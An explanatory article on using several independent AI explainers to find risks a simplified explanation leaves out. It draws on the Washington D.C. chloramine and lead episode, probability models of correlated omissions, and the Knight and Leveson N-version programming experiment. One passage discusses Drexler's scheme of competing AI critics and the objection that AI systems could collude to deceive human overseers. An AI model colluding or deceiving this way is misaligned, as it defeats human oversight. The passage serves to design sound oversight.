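# Comparing simplified explanations from several AI teachers to find omitted risks

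## What is an AI teacher, and why ask more than one?

An AI teacher is an AI system that explains a plan or a subject to a person who could not work it out unaided. The stakes are highest when that person must also make a decision. For example, an official or a company director may have to approve another AI system's plan, which may depend on more data, modelling and specialist knowledge than they could check. They instead read a simplified explanation, which leaves out detail or makes it less precise so that they can follow it.

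Suppose an AI system proposes that a city's water utility disinfect its water with chloramine, a compound of chlorine and ammonia, instead of chlorine. The utility's director is not a chemist and asks an AI teacher to explain the plan. The director learns that chloramine forms fewer potentially harmful by-products than chlorine and is one of the cheaper alternatives. Both points are true and favour the plan, but the explanation omits that the change can release lead from old pipes into drinking water. A director who knew that would ask how many lead pipes the city has, and might withhold approval until the plan included protection against corrosion. The possible release of lead is the decisive factor in this example, meaning a fact about a plan that would change a careful reader's judgement of its risk.

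### Simplifications, false statements and omissions

Most of what a teacher leaves out does no harm. For example, an explanation might treat "by-products" as a single substance, although the word covers several groups of chemicals, but the director would make the same decision with the fuller account.

An omission, the absence of a decisive factor from an explanation, is harder to catch than a false statement because there is no sentence to check. If the teacher wrote that chloramine forms no by-products, any water chemist could point to the sentence and correct it. But a fact-checker could confirm every claim in the account of by-products and cost without considering the risk from lead.

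Simplification is unavoidable. In 1994 the biologist Jack Cohen and the mathematician Ian Stewart introduced the name "lies-to-children" for explanations that are technically wrong but help a learner get started, such as the picture of an atom as a tiny solar system. In their view, any description simple enough for a human mind to grasp is a lie of this kind. Such lies are acceptable in schools because later lessons correct them, but the director has to sign before any later lesson.

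A reader also can't tell from a single explanation what it lacks. It has to leave out nearly everything about the plan, including details as minor as the make of the pumps, so the omission of lead doesn't stand out. The absence of a warning might mean that there is no danger, but it might equally mean that the teacher thought the matter too technical for a director or never considered it. The director can ask whether anything was left out, but the teacher may judge what matters the same way it did the first time. The director could find out by asking about lead pipes, but only someone who already suspected the danger would think to ask.

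### What happened in Washington

The chemistry in the example is real, and so is most of the history. In November 2000 the Washington Aqueduct, which treats the drinking water of Washington, D.C., replaced chlorine with chloramine to reduce by-products. The change cut them by an estimated 47% on average, according to EPA's *Changes in Lead Levels during Annual Switch to Free Chlorine*, a 2004 page from the US Environmental Protection Agency. A later fact sheet, EPA's *Elevated Lead in D.C. Drinking Water*, adds that chloramine is easy to install and among the less expensive alternatives. A teacher who praised the plan for these reasons would have been right.

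Lead levels then rose steeply. EPA requires a utility to act when more than a tenth of its tap samples from high-risk homes contain over 15 parts per billion (ppb) of lead, so the usual measure is the 90th percentile, the level that only the highest tenth of samples exceed. That level rose from 8 ppb to 75 ppb in the year from July 2001 (Washington Aqueduct and CH2M HILL, *Desktop Corrosion Control Study*, 2004), and more than half the samples exceeded 15 ppb. By the time the story became public in January 2004, tests had found more than 4,000 homes above 15 ppb and hundreds above 300 ppb (Renner, *Out of Plumb*, 2009). An estimated 18% of the roughly 130,000 residences on the system had lead service pipes (Adler, *Lead*, 2004).

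In the mid-1990s, Washington's water operators raised the chlorine dose to control bacteria. EPA concluded that the strongly oxidising water had probably coated the inside of the lead pipes with lead dioxide, which hardly dissolves under those conditions. Chloramine is a weaker oxidant, and once it replaced chlorine, the coating probably changed into other lead compounds that dissolve more easily, especially when the water's acidity fluctuates, as it did there. EPA therefore blamed a combination of factors rather than the disinfectant alone.

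In April 2004, the Aqueduct's yearly temporary return to chlorine provided a natural test. Lead fell to as little as a tenth of its earlier level at some of the houses the utility was monitoring, though EPA warned against drawing firm conclusions from so few sites. As a lasting remedy, the Aqueduct began adding orthophosphate, a corrosion inhibitor, to the whole supply in August 2004 while keeping chloramine, and lead later fell below the limit. The omitted fact would therefore have added a condition to the plan without necessarily ruling it out.

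The change to chloramine may have raised blood lead outside Washington too. Miranda, Kim and colleagues (2006), in *Changes in Blood Lead Levels Associated with Use of Chloramines*, analysed 7,270 records from Wayne County, North Carolina, most of them blood tests of children linked to housing and water data. They found signs of this effect, which was smaller in newer housing.

The danger was easy to miss partly because of where it arose. Lead generally enters drinking water after it leaves the treatment plant, as explained in *District of Columbia's Drinking Water* (2005), a review by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. Measurements at the plant would therefore have shown nothing wrong. Responsibility was also divided: the Aqueduct treated the water, a separate utility delivered it and tested the taps, and EPA oversaw both. An explanation of the treatment plant alone could have covered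 the plant fully and still missed the lead.

The utility's notice to its customers shows how an omission can mislead lay readers. The law required the utility to tell them about the excess lead, and it did so in a small part of a glossy brochure about lead from all sources. Renner describes an independent investigation that found the brochure did not convey that about half the homes in the latest round of tests were above 15 ppb. Customers could read the brochure and learn a good deal about lead without learning that their own water had changed.

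The AI system, the director and the AI teachers in the example are fictional. Human engineers and regulators made the real decision in Washington, and they seem to have lacked the crucial knowledge. "We didn't know it at the time," the Aqueduct's general manager, Thomas Jacobus, told The Washington Times (2004). EPA had published a manual in August 1999 with a chapter on the lead problems that can arise when utilities also have to meet other water rules. The manual shows that EPA knew the rules could conflict in general, but not that anyone had predicted this particular conflict.

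The fictional plan is set in the present, when the link between chloramine and lead is on public record and a capable AI teacher can be expected to know about it. In 2000, a director could have consulted a dozen advisers and heard nothing about lead because none of them knew about the link. Today, a teacher that fails to mention lead is more likely to have chosen to leave it out of a short explanation, so asking another might reveal the risk.

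### Asking several teachers

The proposal is to give several AI teachers the same plan, keep them from seeing one another's answers, and compare their explanations. Each factor has three possible results. All the teachers may mention it, as they probably would with by-products. At least one may mention it while at least one leaves it out, which is a one-sided mention. Or they may all leave it out, which is a shared omission if the factor is decisive.

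If only one of the three teachers mentions lead, the director can ask the other two about lead pipes, a question that nothing in their explanations would have prompted. If all three leave lead out, the director has three favourable explanations but knows no more about the lead than after reading one. The director may even be worse off, if three matching explanations inspire more confidence than one. The chance that all three omit lead depends on how often each teacher omits it and whether they tend to omit it together.

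The idea of having AI systems check one another is fairly old. The researcher Eric Drexler recalls that Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, urged him in a conversation around 1990 to publish it. Drexler developed it in a technical report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), and later reprinted the argument with comments from 2025 in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*. The approach is meant to let people use answers from systems much more capable than themselves without having to trust any one of them. Drexler proposes that several different systems suggest answers while others act as critics, so that a deception fails if even one critic exposes it. For plans, AI systems compete to write proposals, other AI systems compete to identify problems with them, and people use that advice to choose between the proposals.

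The standard objection is that the systems would collude. Drexler replies that collusion depends on conditions that designers can control. It is easier among a few similar systems that communicate freely, and harder among many different ones that have little contact and lack information about the wider situation. This is a strong answer to deliberate deception, but two teachers could both leave out the lead without intending to or communicating, because they learned from much the same text and learned much the same things about what lay readers want to hear. Keeping them apart would not prevent this. Of the safeguards Drexler lists, making the systems different from one another addresses the problem most directly.

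### Products that consult several models

Software of this kind reached ordinary users in late 2025 and 2026. In November 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, released LLM Council, which VentureBeat's *A weekend vibe code hack by Andrej Karpathy* describes as a weekend project for reading a book with several AIs. According to Karpathy's description, reproduced in Language Log's *LLM Council*, it sends a question to several language models and has them review and rank one another's work, and then a "chairman" model writes the final response. In February 2026 the search company Perplexity released Model Council, which runs a question on three models and has another model combine the results and show where they agree and diverge. Design Compass' *Perflexity Model Council, combining answers from multiple AIs* (2026) reports that Perplexity gave "blind spots" as a reason for using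 more than one model.

Microsoft's version comes closest to what the water director needs. Its Researcher tool gained a Council mode in March 2026, in which an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model each write a complete report on the same question. *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026) presents this as a way for each model to surface facts that "the other may overlook". A third model summarises where the reports agree, where they diverge and what each alone contributes. Microsoft keeps both full reports available beside the summary, so a reader can look for points that only one report mentions without relying on the summary to catch them.

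Other designs could remove what the director is looking for. OneAnswerAI, a mobile app that queries models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, accepts only information that a consensus of the models supports, according to Foroudian's November 2026 article, *OneAnswerAI compares AI models for answers*. The rule is a sensible guard against invented facts, since three models seldom invent the same one by chance. Applied to the water plan, however, it would treat a warning about lead from only one model as a probable error. The app also flags disagreements, so the warning might appear as a flag, but it would be left out of the combined answer.

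Several AI teachers are sometimes one model in different roles. Duke University's *Using an AI council to improve reasoning verification and decision making* (2026) recommends a council with roles such as a skeptic, a citation checker and a final synthesizer. It describes the council as "a structured prompt or workflow", so a single model can play every role. An instruction to be skeptical may well draw out a point that the first answer omitted, but the skeptic has no information that the other roles lack.

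### Independent and correlated errors

The value of asking several teachers instead of one depends largely on how their errors are related. Errors are independent when knowing that one teacher erred does not change the probability that another did. Suppose the director discovers that the first teacher left out the lead. If the errors are independent, this discovery does not make it more likely that the second teacher left it out too. If the errors are correlated, meaning they occur together more often than independence would predict, the second teacher is more likely to have made the same omission, and a third or fourth teacher may add little.

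AI teachers can make the same mistakes even when they come from different companies, use different models and answer in separate conversations. Engineers met this problem decades ago in N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program so that comparing the outputs will reveal mistakes. AI teachers have further reasons to make the same mistakes, since their makers may train them on overlapping text and reward them for explaining things in similar ways.

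Different AI models can give very similar answers. *When every AI model gives the same advice* (Neely, 2026) summarises an experiment in which Cody Collier put everyday questions to 65 models from 30 companies and recorded 127,918 answers. When asked which book would change the user's life, the models gave the same title 73 times in 100. When asked where to put $10,000, they named an index fund in 98% of the answers that named anything. When Collier told them to avoid the obvious answer, they converged on the same second choice. This is one person's work, though an independent recount of the data found the same pattern. Agreeing on a book is not an error, but the models converged on questions with many acceptable answers, and deciding what to mention in a short explanation is also a question of that kind.

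## What do agreement and disagreement between teachers tell a reader?

The water director's case shows how the value of a second teacher depends on how often each teacher omits a decisive factor and how strongly their omissions are correlated. Suppose for now that the release of lead is a real danger, and the only uncertainty is whether the director will hear about it.

### Two teachers and one decisive factor

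Let each teacher omit the lead with probability q. Give a teacher a score of 1 for omitting it and 0 for mentioning it. The product of the two scores is 1 only when both teachers omit the lead, so the probability that both omit it equals the average of that product. If the scores were independent, the average would be q × q. Otherwise it differs from q² by the covariance of the scores, which measures how far they rise and fall together. The covariance equals the correlation r times the variance of a score, and a score that is 1 with probability q has variance q(1 − q). Therefore:

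P(both omit) = q² + rq(1 − q)

The first teacher omits the lead with probability q in total. Subtract the cases in which the second teacher omits it too, and q(1 − q)(1 − r) remains as the probability that only the first omits it. The same holds for the second teacher, which gives the probability that exactly one of them mentions the lead:

P(one-sided mention) = 2q(1 − q)(1 − r)

*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026), a study of groups of AI agents, gives an easier way to picture r. With probability r, the two teachers share a single outcome, as if set by one coin toss; otherwise, their outcomes are independent. They can disagree only in the independent cases, which is why the second formula contains the factor 1 − r.

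If each teacher omits the lead 20% of the time, the results are as follows.

| Outcome | r = 0 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Both omit the lead | 0.04 | 0.136 |
| Only one mentions it | 0.32 | 0.128 |
| Both mention it | 0.64 | 0.736 |

With one teacher, the director has a 20% chance of hearing nothing about the lead. An independent second teacher cuts that to 4%, but a correlated one cuts it only to 13.6%. The correlation of 0.6 removes 60% of the second teacher's benefit, for any value of q. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) derives the same result for AI agents that serve as backups for one another, showing that a designer who assumes independence underestimates how often both fail.

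Correlation also makes the teachers agree more often, whether they are right or wrong. *The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents* (2023) has the same pattern for pairs of classifiers: the covariance is added to the probability of each kind of agreement and subtracted from the probability of each kind of disagreement. The director therefore sees matching explanations more often, but they are less reassuring. When the two teachers agree about the lead, both leave it out 6% of the time if they are independent and 16% of the time if r is 0.6.

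A correlation of 0.6 is plausible. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.56 between the errors of GPT, Claude and Grok models when judging which of two responses was better. Judging is a different task from explaining, so the figure is only a rough guide to how strongly omissions are correlated. They also use a standard formula, n / (1 + (n − 1)r), to convert n judges with correlation r into an equivalent number of independent ones. At r = 0.6, two judges count as 1.25 independent ones, and no number of judges counts as more than 1.67. The conversion describes how precisely the group estimates an average, and Hossain and colleagues caution that it does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

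The r in these formulas is the correlation between outcomes (omitted or mentioned), not the correlation between the teachers' underlying opinions of how important the lead is. *The Price of Correlated Tests* (2026) makes this distinction for safety tests that an AI model passes when a hidden score exceeds a threshold. If half the models pass each test, a correlation of 0.6 between the hidden scores produces a correlation of only about 0.41 between the results.

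A pair of teachers with a lower correlation can still omit a risk together more often if each teacher is less reliable. Two careful teachers who each omit the lead 5% of the time, with r = 0.6, both omit it 3.1% of the time, compared with 4% for two independent teachers who each omit it 20% of the time. A director choosing between a pair of excellent, similar teachers and a pair of mediocre, different ones would need to know both the individual omission rates and the correlation.

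### How much is silence worth?

In practice the director doesn't know whether the plan contains a danger. Suppose that 30% of plans like this one contain a decisive factor of this kind, and that teachers never invent one. Out of 1,000 plans, 300 contain the factor, and a single teacher who omits it 20% of the time leaves it out of 60 explanations. The teacher also mentions no such factor when explaining the 700 plans without one. So 60 of the 760 explanations that mention no decisive factor, or 7.9%, omit one that exists.

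If a second, independent teacher is also silent, 12 of the 300 dangerous plans remain alongside the 700 safe ones, and the probability that the plan is dangerous falls to 1.7%. If r is 0.6, about 41 dangerous plans remain and the probability is 5.5%. The second silence then lowers the probability much less than the first, which lowered it from 30% to 7.9%. A director who wrongly assumes that the teachers are independent in this case will put the remaining risk at less than a third of its true value.

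These figures depend on the teacher being likely to mention the danger if it exists. Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Damned by Faint Praise*, use a railway timetable as an example. A traveller who doesn't find Oxford on the timetable can conclude that the train won't stop there, because the timetable is supposed to list every stop. They call this completeness epistemic closure, and it comes in degrees. A short explanation for a layperson is much less complete than a timetable.

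Harris and colleagues tested this reasoning on 95 students, who rated an applicant for a mathematics degree before and after reading a reference. The reference said only that the applicant was punctual and tried to look smart. Ratings fell when it came from the applicant's mathematics teacher, and participants explained that the teacher had left out the applicant's ability. The same words had no reliable effect when they came from a tutor who met the applicant once a term. In the formal version of the argument, silence counts against a claim only if the source would be less likely to stay silent if the claim were true. A source who knows nothing about the subject would be silent either way, so that silence isn't evidence for or against the claim.

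In the director's case, an AI teacher that read a description of the treatment plant but nothing about the city's pipes is like the uninformed tutor. Its failure to mention lead should leave the 30% unchanged. A teacher with access to the pipe records would have been more likely to mention the danger, so its silence should count for more.

If teachers sometimes say explicitly that a danger is absent, their silence is weaker evidence of safety. Eva and Hartmann (2017), in *When No Reason For Is A Reason Against*, consider someone who leaves a fan on overnight because there is no good reason to think it dangerous. They prove that failing to find an argument for a claim can lower its probability, provided that true claims tend to have more arguments in their favour and that arguments are easier to find when there are more of them. But they warn that a person who counts the lack of arguments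 for danger should normally also count the lack of arguments for safety. If teachers explicitly rule out lead in half of the plans where it poses no danger, only 350 safe plans get a silent explanation. The 60 explanations that hide a danger are then among 410 silent ones, so the probability of a lead danger after one silent teacher is 14.6% instead of 7.9%. The director should prefer an explanation that says someone checked the pipes to one that doesn't mention them.

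### Why separate teachers omit the same things

The most familiar reason for discounting agreement is copying. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes, and a rumour that a listener hears from a second, third and fourth person. The extra voices seem to add nothing, because they only repeat the first. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, objects that the principle Goldman draws on is not true in general. The calculation above is compatible with both views, since a second silence adds nothing if r is 1 but adds something if r is 0.6. The obvious remedy for copying would be to keep the teachers apart.

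Keeping the teachers apart would not be enough to prevent them from omitting the same risks. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, studied N-version programming, in which separate teams write versions of the same program. Engineers had borrowed the idea from hardware, where a spare gives the expected protection because parts mostly wear out independently. Eckhardt and Lee found that the programs would still tend to fail together even if the teams really did work independently.

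Eckhardt and Lee's model applies to omissions with little change. In the adapted model, the director draws two teachers independently and at random from a large population of possible teachers, and the teachers never communicate. A factor's difficulty is the proportion of the population that would leave it out. Eckhardt and Lee called the corresponding quantity for programs the intensity of coincident errors. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) calls it the difficulty function, because it assigns a difficulty to every input a program may have to handle.

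For any one factor, the two teachers' omissions are independent. If the factor's difficulty is 0.9, the probability that both omit it is 0.9 × 0.9. But the director does not know which factor will decide this plan, or how difficult it is, so the relevant figure is the average of the squared difficulties over all the factors that might. The average of a set of squares always equals the square of the average plus the variance:

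P(both omit) = (mean difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

The first term is what the director would calculate by assuming independence. The second term, a variance, is the error from that assumption. Because a variance is never negative, assuming independence makes the teachers look safer than they are unless every factor is equally difficult. Eckhardt and Lee considered equal difficulty unlikely in most applications, and it seems no more likely for explanations.

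They illustrate the effect with two coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, under another with probability 0.6, and the two conditions are equally likely. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, so if the coins were independent, both would land tails with probability 0.25. The actual probability is 0.26, the average of 0.16 (0.4 × 0.4) and 0.36 (0.6 × 0.6). It is higher because the same condition applies to both coins, even though neither coin affects the other.

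The difference is small for the coins because 0.4 and 0.6 are close together. It is larger for a plan with ten possible decisive factors, each equally likely to be the one that matters, if nine have a difficulty of 0.05 and one has a difficulty of 0.9. On average, a teacher omits the decisive factor 13.5% of the time. If omissions were independent, two teachers would both omit it about 1.8% of the time (0.135²). They actually both omit it 8.3% of the time, more than four times as often, and the hard factor accounts for 97% of these joint omissions. This spread of difficulties produces a correlation of 0.56 between the teachers' omissions, even though the teachers have had no contact.

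The correlation arises because one omission suggests that the factor is hard. Before consulting anyone, the director has a one in ten chance of facing the hard factor. If the first teacher omitted the factor that matters, the chance that it is the hard one rises to two in three, and the chance that the second teacher also omits it rises from 13.5% to 62%. Littlewood and colleagues give the same explanation for programs. If one version fails, the input is more likely to have been difficult, so another version is more likely to fail on it too.

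Adding more teachers helps little with the hard factor. Five teachers all miss it 59% of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). The director would need 29 teachers for a 95% chance that at least one mentions it, compared with one teacher for an easy factor. If there is a 30% probability that the hard factor is present, five teachers not mentioning it lowers that probability only to 20%.

Littlewood and colleagues give an example in which a program faces five possible inputs of different difficulty. A randomly chosen program fails with probability 0.0058. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together with probability 0.0000336, but in the model the probability is 0.0037, about 110 times as high. Adding a second program prevents only about a third of the failures, because nearly all of them come from two inputs that most programs get wrong. The numbers are contrived, and they doubt that anyone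 could measure the difficulty function for a new project, since that would take many independently written programs. They regard the model as a reason to reject a claim of independence, but it doesn't show how reliable a given pair of programs is.

The model also shows why a single correlation is a poor guide to larger groups. Eckhardt and Lee doubted that one coefficient could capture a risk that varies from input to input. In the ten-factor example, with one hard factor, r is 0.56, the average teacher omits 13.5% of the factors, and the chance that twenty teachers all omit the factor that matters is 1.2%. If a single random draw sometimes determined the result for every teacher at once, that chance would be 7.5% with the same correlation and average. Any two teachers would show the same pattern of omissions in both cases, so the director could not tell the cases apart by studying pairs.

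For programmers, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) traces difficulty to shared training, programming languages and reference materials, which lead people to misread a task in the same way. An AI teacher might tend to leave out a factor that the usual texts seldom connect with the plan, or one that takes too long to explain to a layperson. The release of lead in Washington, which nobody involved seems to have foreseen in 2000, had a difficulty close to 1 at the time. If the difficulty were exactly 1, the director's 30% would stay the same no matter how many teachers left the factor out.

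The same mechanism appears when a user asks one model the same question repeatedly. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) examines why separate runs of a model settle on the same wrong answer. It estimates how much agreement would remain if the runs were independent apart from the model's preferences on each problem. Those preferences still produce agreement on wrong answers, whereas a general preference for certain answers across problems does not explain it. Separate runs can therefore make the same problem-specific mistake without seeing one another's answers.

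Applied to teachers, the Eckhardt and Lee model assumes that they all come from the same population and so find the same things hard. Littlewood and colleagues also describe an extension by Littlewood and Miller, in which teachers use different methods. What is hard for one teacher may then be easy for another, so their failures can even be negatively correlated.

### A lone mention is a reason to look

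If teachers never invent risks, a warning about lead from one teacher proves that the danger exists, even if all the others omit it. When every teacher omits it, their agreement makes the danger less likely but can't rule it out, no matter how many teachers there are. With two teachers and r = 0.6, a warning from only one raises the director's estimate of the probability of danger from 30% to 100%, while silence from both lowers it to 5.5%.

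A factor that only one teacher mentions also gives the director something specific to ask about, unlike a factor that every teacher omits. The overlap between two explanations may allow an estimate of how many factors both missed, but the estimate wouldn't identify them.

The director should therefore read every explanation for differences rather than take a vote, because one mention of a danger is enough and additional teachers can't cancel it. Suppose five teachers explain the plan and the danger is the hard factor, which each of them mentions 10% of the time. At least one of the five mentions it 41% of the time, but a majority does so less than 1% of the time. A director who accepted only what most teachers said would miss the danger more often than with one teacher. Eckhardt and Lee found the same problem in software that follows the majority of its versions. On any input that more than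 half of programmers get wrong, extra versions make the combined result worse.

A majority vote can miss many correct answers that at least one model gave. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on that country's law. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority answer was right on only 84.3%, which was worse than the best single model's 90.5%. The paper concludes that no rule for combining the answers can recover what the group "knows" without outside knowledge. This is a fair warning to anyone who hopes to pick out the lone correct model automatically. The director can get outside knowledge, though, because if one teacher warns about lead, someone can inspect the pipes.

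Agreement is more useful when the teachers answer a question that someone has already asked. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) uses the proportion of models that give the same answer as a measure of confidence, including to decide when to give no answer. This can work partly because mistakes in a calculation may produce many different wrong numbers, so several models are less likely to reach the same one by chance. Omissions lack this safeguard, because two teachers may omit lead for different reasons and the director will still see the same gap in both explanations.

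Even agreement on explicit answers can mislead. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three language models classified school students' difficulties from transcripts of mathematics tutoring. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, the models scored 0.76 to 0.78 with one another but only 0.52 to 0.60 with the human raters' agreed answers. Someone who saw only how well the models agreed with one another would have thought the classifications much more accurate than they were.

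### When teachers invent risks

Real teachers sometimes warn of dangers that don't exist or don't apply to the plan in question. A teacher might warn about lead in a city that replaced its last lead pipe years ago. Suppose that when a danger is absent, each teacher independently raises a false alarm with probability f. If only one teacher mentions a danger, then either the other teacher omitted a real danger or the first raised a false alarm.

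Suppose the false-alarm rate f is 5%, r is 0.6 for omissions, and the other figures stay the same. Of 1,000 plans, the 300 dangerous ones produce about 38 lone mentions. The 700 safe ones produce about 67, because exactly one teacher raises a false alarm in 9.5% of them. A lone mention is therefore correct only 37% of the time. The table shows the probability that the danger is real for several false-alarm rates.

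| False alarms per teacher | Both silent (r = 0.6) | Lone mention (r = 0.6) | Lone mention (r = 0) | Both mention (r = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 5.6% | 73% | 87% | almost 100% |
| 5% | 6.1% | 37% | 59% | 99% |
| 10% | 6.7% | 23% | 43% | 97% |

A lone mention loses value fastest. With correlated omissions and a false-alarm rate of 10%, it lowers the probability of the danger from the director's initial 30% to 23%. Correlated teachers tend either both to mention a real danger or both to miss it, so when only one mentions a danger, that teacher more likely invented it. A lone mention lowers the probability below 30% once the false-alarm rate exceeds about 7%. Even at 10%, the danger is more than three times as likely after a lone mention as after shared silence (6.7%), so the director should still look first at dangers only one teacher mentions.

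False alarms could also be correlated, for example if AI teachers learned to attach the same stock warnings to every plan. If they had the same correlation as the omissions, a lone mention at a 5% false-alarm rate would again be correct 59% of the time, as with independent teachers, because the correlation would make lone mentions of real and false dangers rarer in the same proportion. However, a warning from both teachers would be correct 91% of the time instead of 99%.

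Whether a teacher's warning is stronger evidence than its silence depends on whether teachers more often omit real dangers or invent false ones. *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?* (Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir, 2005) compares positive and negative results from a test, such as one for whether a drug is toxic. When both possibilities start out equally likely, a positive result from a reasonably good test is more convincing than a negative one if the test gives fewer false alarms than misses. Suppose a teacher omits 20% of real dangers and gives a warning in 5% of cases where there is no danger. Starting from even odds, its warnings are right 94% of the time and its silence 83%. If the teacher invented dangers more often than it omitted them, its silence would be the better evidence. A request for a short explanation probably makes teachers omit more dangers, since each extra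 warning takes up space, while a request to list every conceivable risk would make them invent more.

False alarms also add up across a whole explanation. If a teacher has a 5% chance of wrongly presenting each of 40 harmless matters as a danger, two independent teachers will produce, on average, nearly four false lone mentions per plan. The teachers will also differ on true but trivial details, such as the make of the pumps. Builders of aircraft and railway systems meet a similar problem when two versions of a program disagree. Littlewood and colleagues point out that the cause may be a design fault or a passing hardware fault, or that the versions may differ even though both are correct.

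A lone mention is worth checking if the burden of the check is less than the harm it would prevent multiplied by the probability that the danger is real. At 23%, the director should accept a burden of up to almost a quarter of that harm, and asking the city about its lead pipes takes almost no effort. A check that took a year of laboratory work would need a higher probability or a more serious danger to justify it.

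A lone mention is a more specific clue when there are more teachers. With five teachers, it is almost impossible that only one will mention an easy danger with a difficulty of 0.05, so a lone mention is either a false alarm or a danger that most teachers leave out. For a hard danger with a difficulty of 0.9 and the same 30% starting probability, a lone mention is correct 41% of the time at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

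## Did independently written programs fail independently?

Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts that programs written by people who never communicate will still fail together more often than chance, because some inputs are hard for all of them. How much more often has to be measured by experiment. Software is well suited to this because a researcher can run a program on a million inputs and count the failures.

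Algirdas Avizienis and Liming Chen introduced N-version programming in two conference papers, published in 1977 and 1978. In this method, separate teams each write a program from the same requirements document, and a computer usually accepts the output that most of the programs give.

Engineers soon relied on the idea. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) mentions the Airbus A310, which had two programs for its slats and flaps and disconnected the system if their outputs differed too much. In the Gothenburg area, Swedish railways turned the signals red when two programs disagreed. Both systems responded to a difference with a safe stop instead of a vote. Similarly, if only one explanation mentions lead, the water director might pause and have someone look at the pipes.

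Others proposed testing two versions by running them on many inputs and accepting every output on which they agreed, so that nobody would have to work out the right answers. A director who takes two favourable explanations as proof that a plan is safe makes the same inference. Two early experiments had judged their own programs this way, so they could have missed any error that both versions contained.

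The approach depended on what Avizienis called its "fundamental conjecture", that programmers who work independently will seldom make similar errors at the same point. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (Knight and Leveson, 1990) quotes the phrase and reports his suggestion that versions might skip the usual checks and still form a highly reliable system.

### 27 programs and a million inputs

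John Knight and Nancy Leveson doubted the conjecture and designed an experiment to test it. Students in advanced computing classes wrote 27 programs for a simplified missile defence system, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. Each program read a set of simulated radar echoes, checked fifteen conditions, most of them geometric, and decided whether to launch an interceptor. Each program produced 241 true-or-false results per input, and any wrong result counted as a failure.

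The students were told not to discuss the work with one another, though they could consult any textbook. Each program then had to pass an acceptance test of 200 random cases. Knight and Leveson used a different set of cases for each program, because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them. They then ran every program on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

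The programs rarely failed. Six of the 27 never did, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. The worst failed on 9,656 inputs, less than 1% of the total.

Individual failure rates are enough to calculate how often the programs should have failed together. If program i fails with probability pᵢ and the failures are independent, the probability that no program fails on a given input is the product of all the terms (1 − pᵢ). Subtracting this and the probability that exactly one fails from 1 gives the probability that two or more fail. Over a million inputs, this comes to about 127 coincident failures, a figure that Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* also gives. The actual number was 1,255, including two inputs on which eight programs failed at once.

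Knight and Leveson divided the gap between the two numbers by the standard deviation expected if the programs failed independently. This gave a z of 100.5, above the 2.33 needed to reject independence with 99% confidence.

A z this large leaves no doubt that the failures were correlated, but a second program was still useful. In the published counts, the average program failed on 702 of the million inputs. The average pair failed together on 13, about 36 times the 0.36 expected if failures were independent. By this rough estimate, a second program still caught 98% of the failures that a single program would have let through.

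In the formula for two teachers, this corresponds to an r of only about 0.02. Because each program failed so rarely, even this small r makes rq(1 − q), about 0.000012, much larger than q², about 0.0000005. The difference is enormous for an aircraft designer who needs less than one failure in a billion. But for a director whose teachers each omit the lead 20% of the time, an r of 0.02 would raise the chance that both omit it only from 4% to 4.3%.

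The average also hides large differences between pairs. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one California program failed on every one of them too. If programs that fail together give the same wrong results, comparing these two would have missed all of the Virginia program's failures. Comparing the Virginia program with the least reliable program would have exposed 287 of them, because that program failed on only 36 of the 323 inputs. However, its own mistakes would also have caused more than 9,000 alarms.

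Every common fault that Knight and Leveson identified involved programs from both universities, so shared schooling doesn't explain the overlap. Comparing all 27 programs would still have exposed every failure, because six of them never failed. A majority vote of all 27 would also have been right every time.

### The case that several programmers forgot

One requirement was to determine whether three radar echoes lie on a straight line. A program can check this by measuring the angle at one point between the lines to the other two. The points are on a straight line if the angle is 0 degrees, with the other two points in the same direction, or 180 degrees, with them on opposite sides. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Their code was correct but incomplete, so this fault is the closest in the experiment to a teacher's omission.

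The same gap had different effects because the programs used different methods around it. It made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those inputs. Comparing the two would therefore have exposed the fault on 194 inputs and missed it on 37. Since 194 in a million is about one input in 5,000, a short trial would probably have shown no difference.

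Another mistake, made by four programmers, rarely caused their programs to fail on the same input. They compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but rounding can make them disagree in borderline cases. This caused between 71 and 206 failures per program, but two or more of the four failed on the same input only eight times.

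Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. They offer several possible reasons for the overlap. Some parts of the problem may be harder for everyone, and the students gave surprisingly similar answers to a questionnaire about which parts had troubled them most. Testing may also remove individual slips but leave common misconceptions. Vague requirements could lead to shared faults too, but Knight and Leveson doubted this was the cause, since they had corrected the document after an earlier experiment exposed its ambiguities.

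They limited their claim to one small application. The result showed that a calculation that assumes independent failures would overstate reliability, but it didn't show that N-version programming doesn't work.

### The dispute over method

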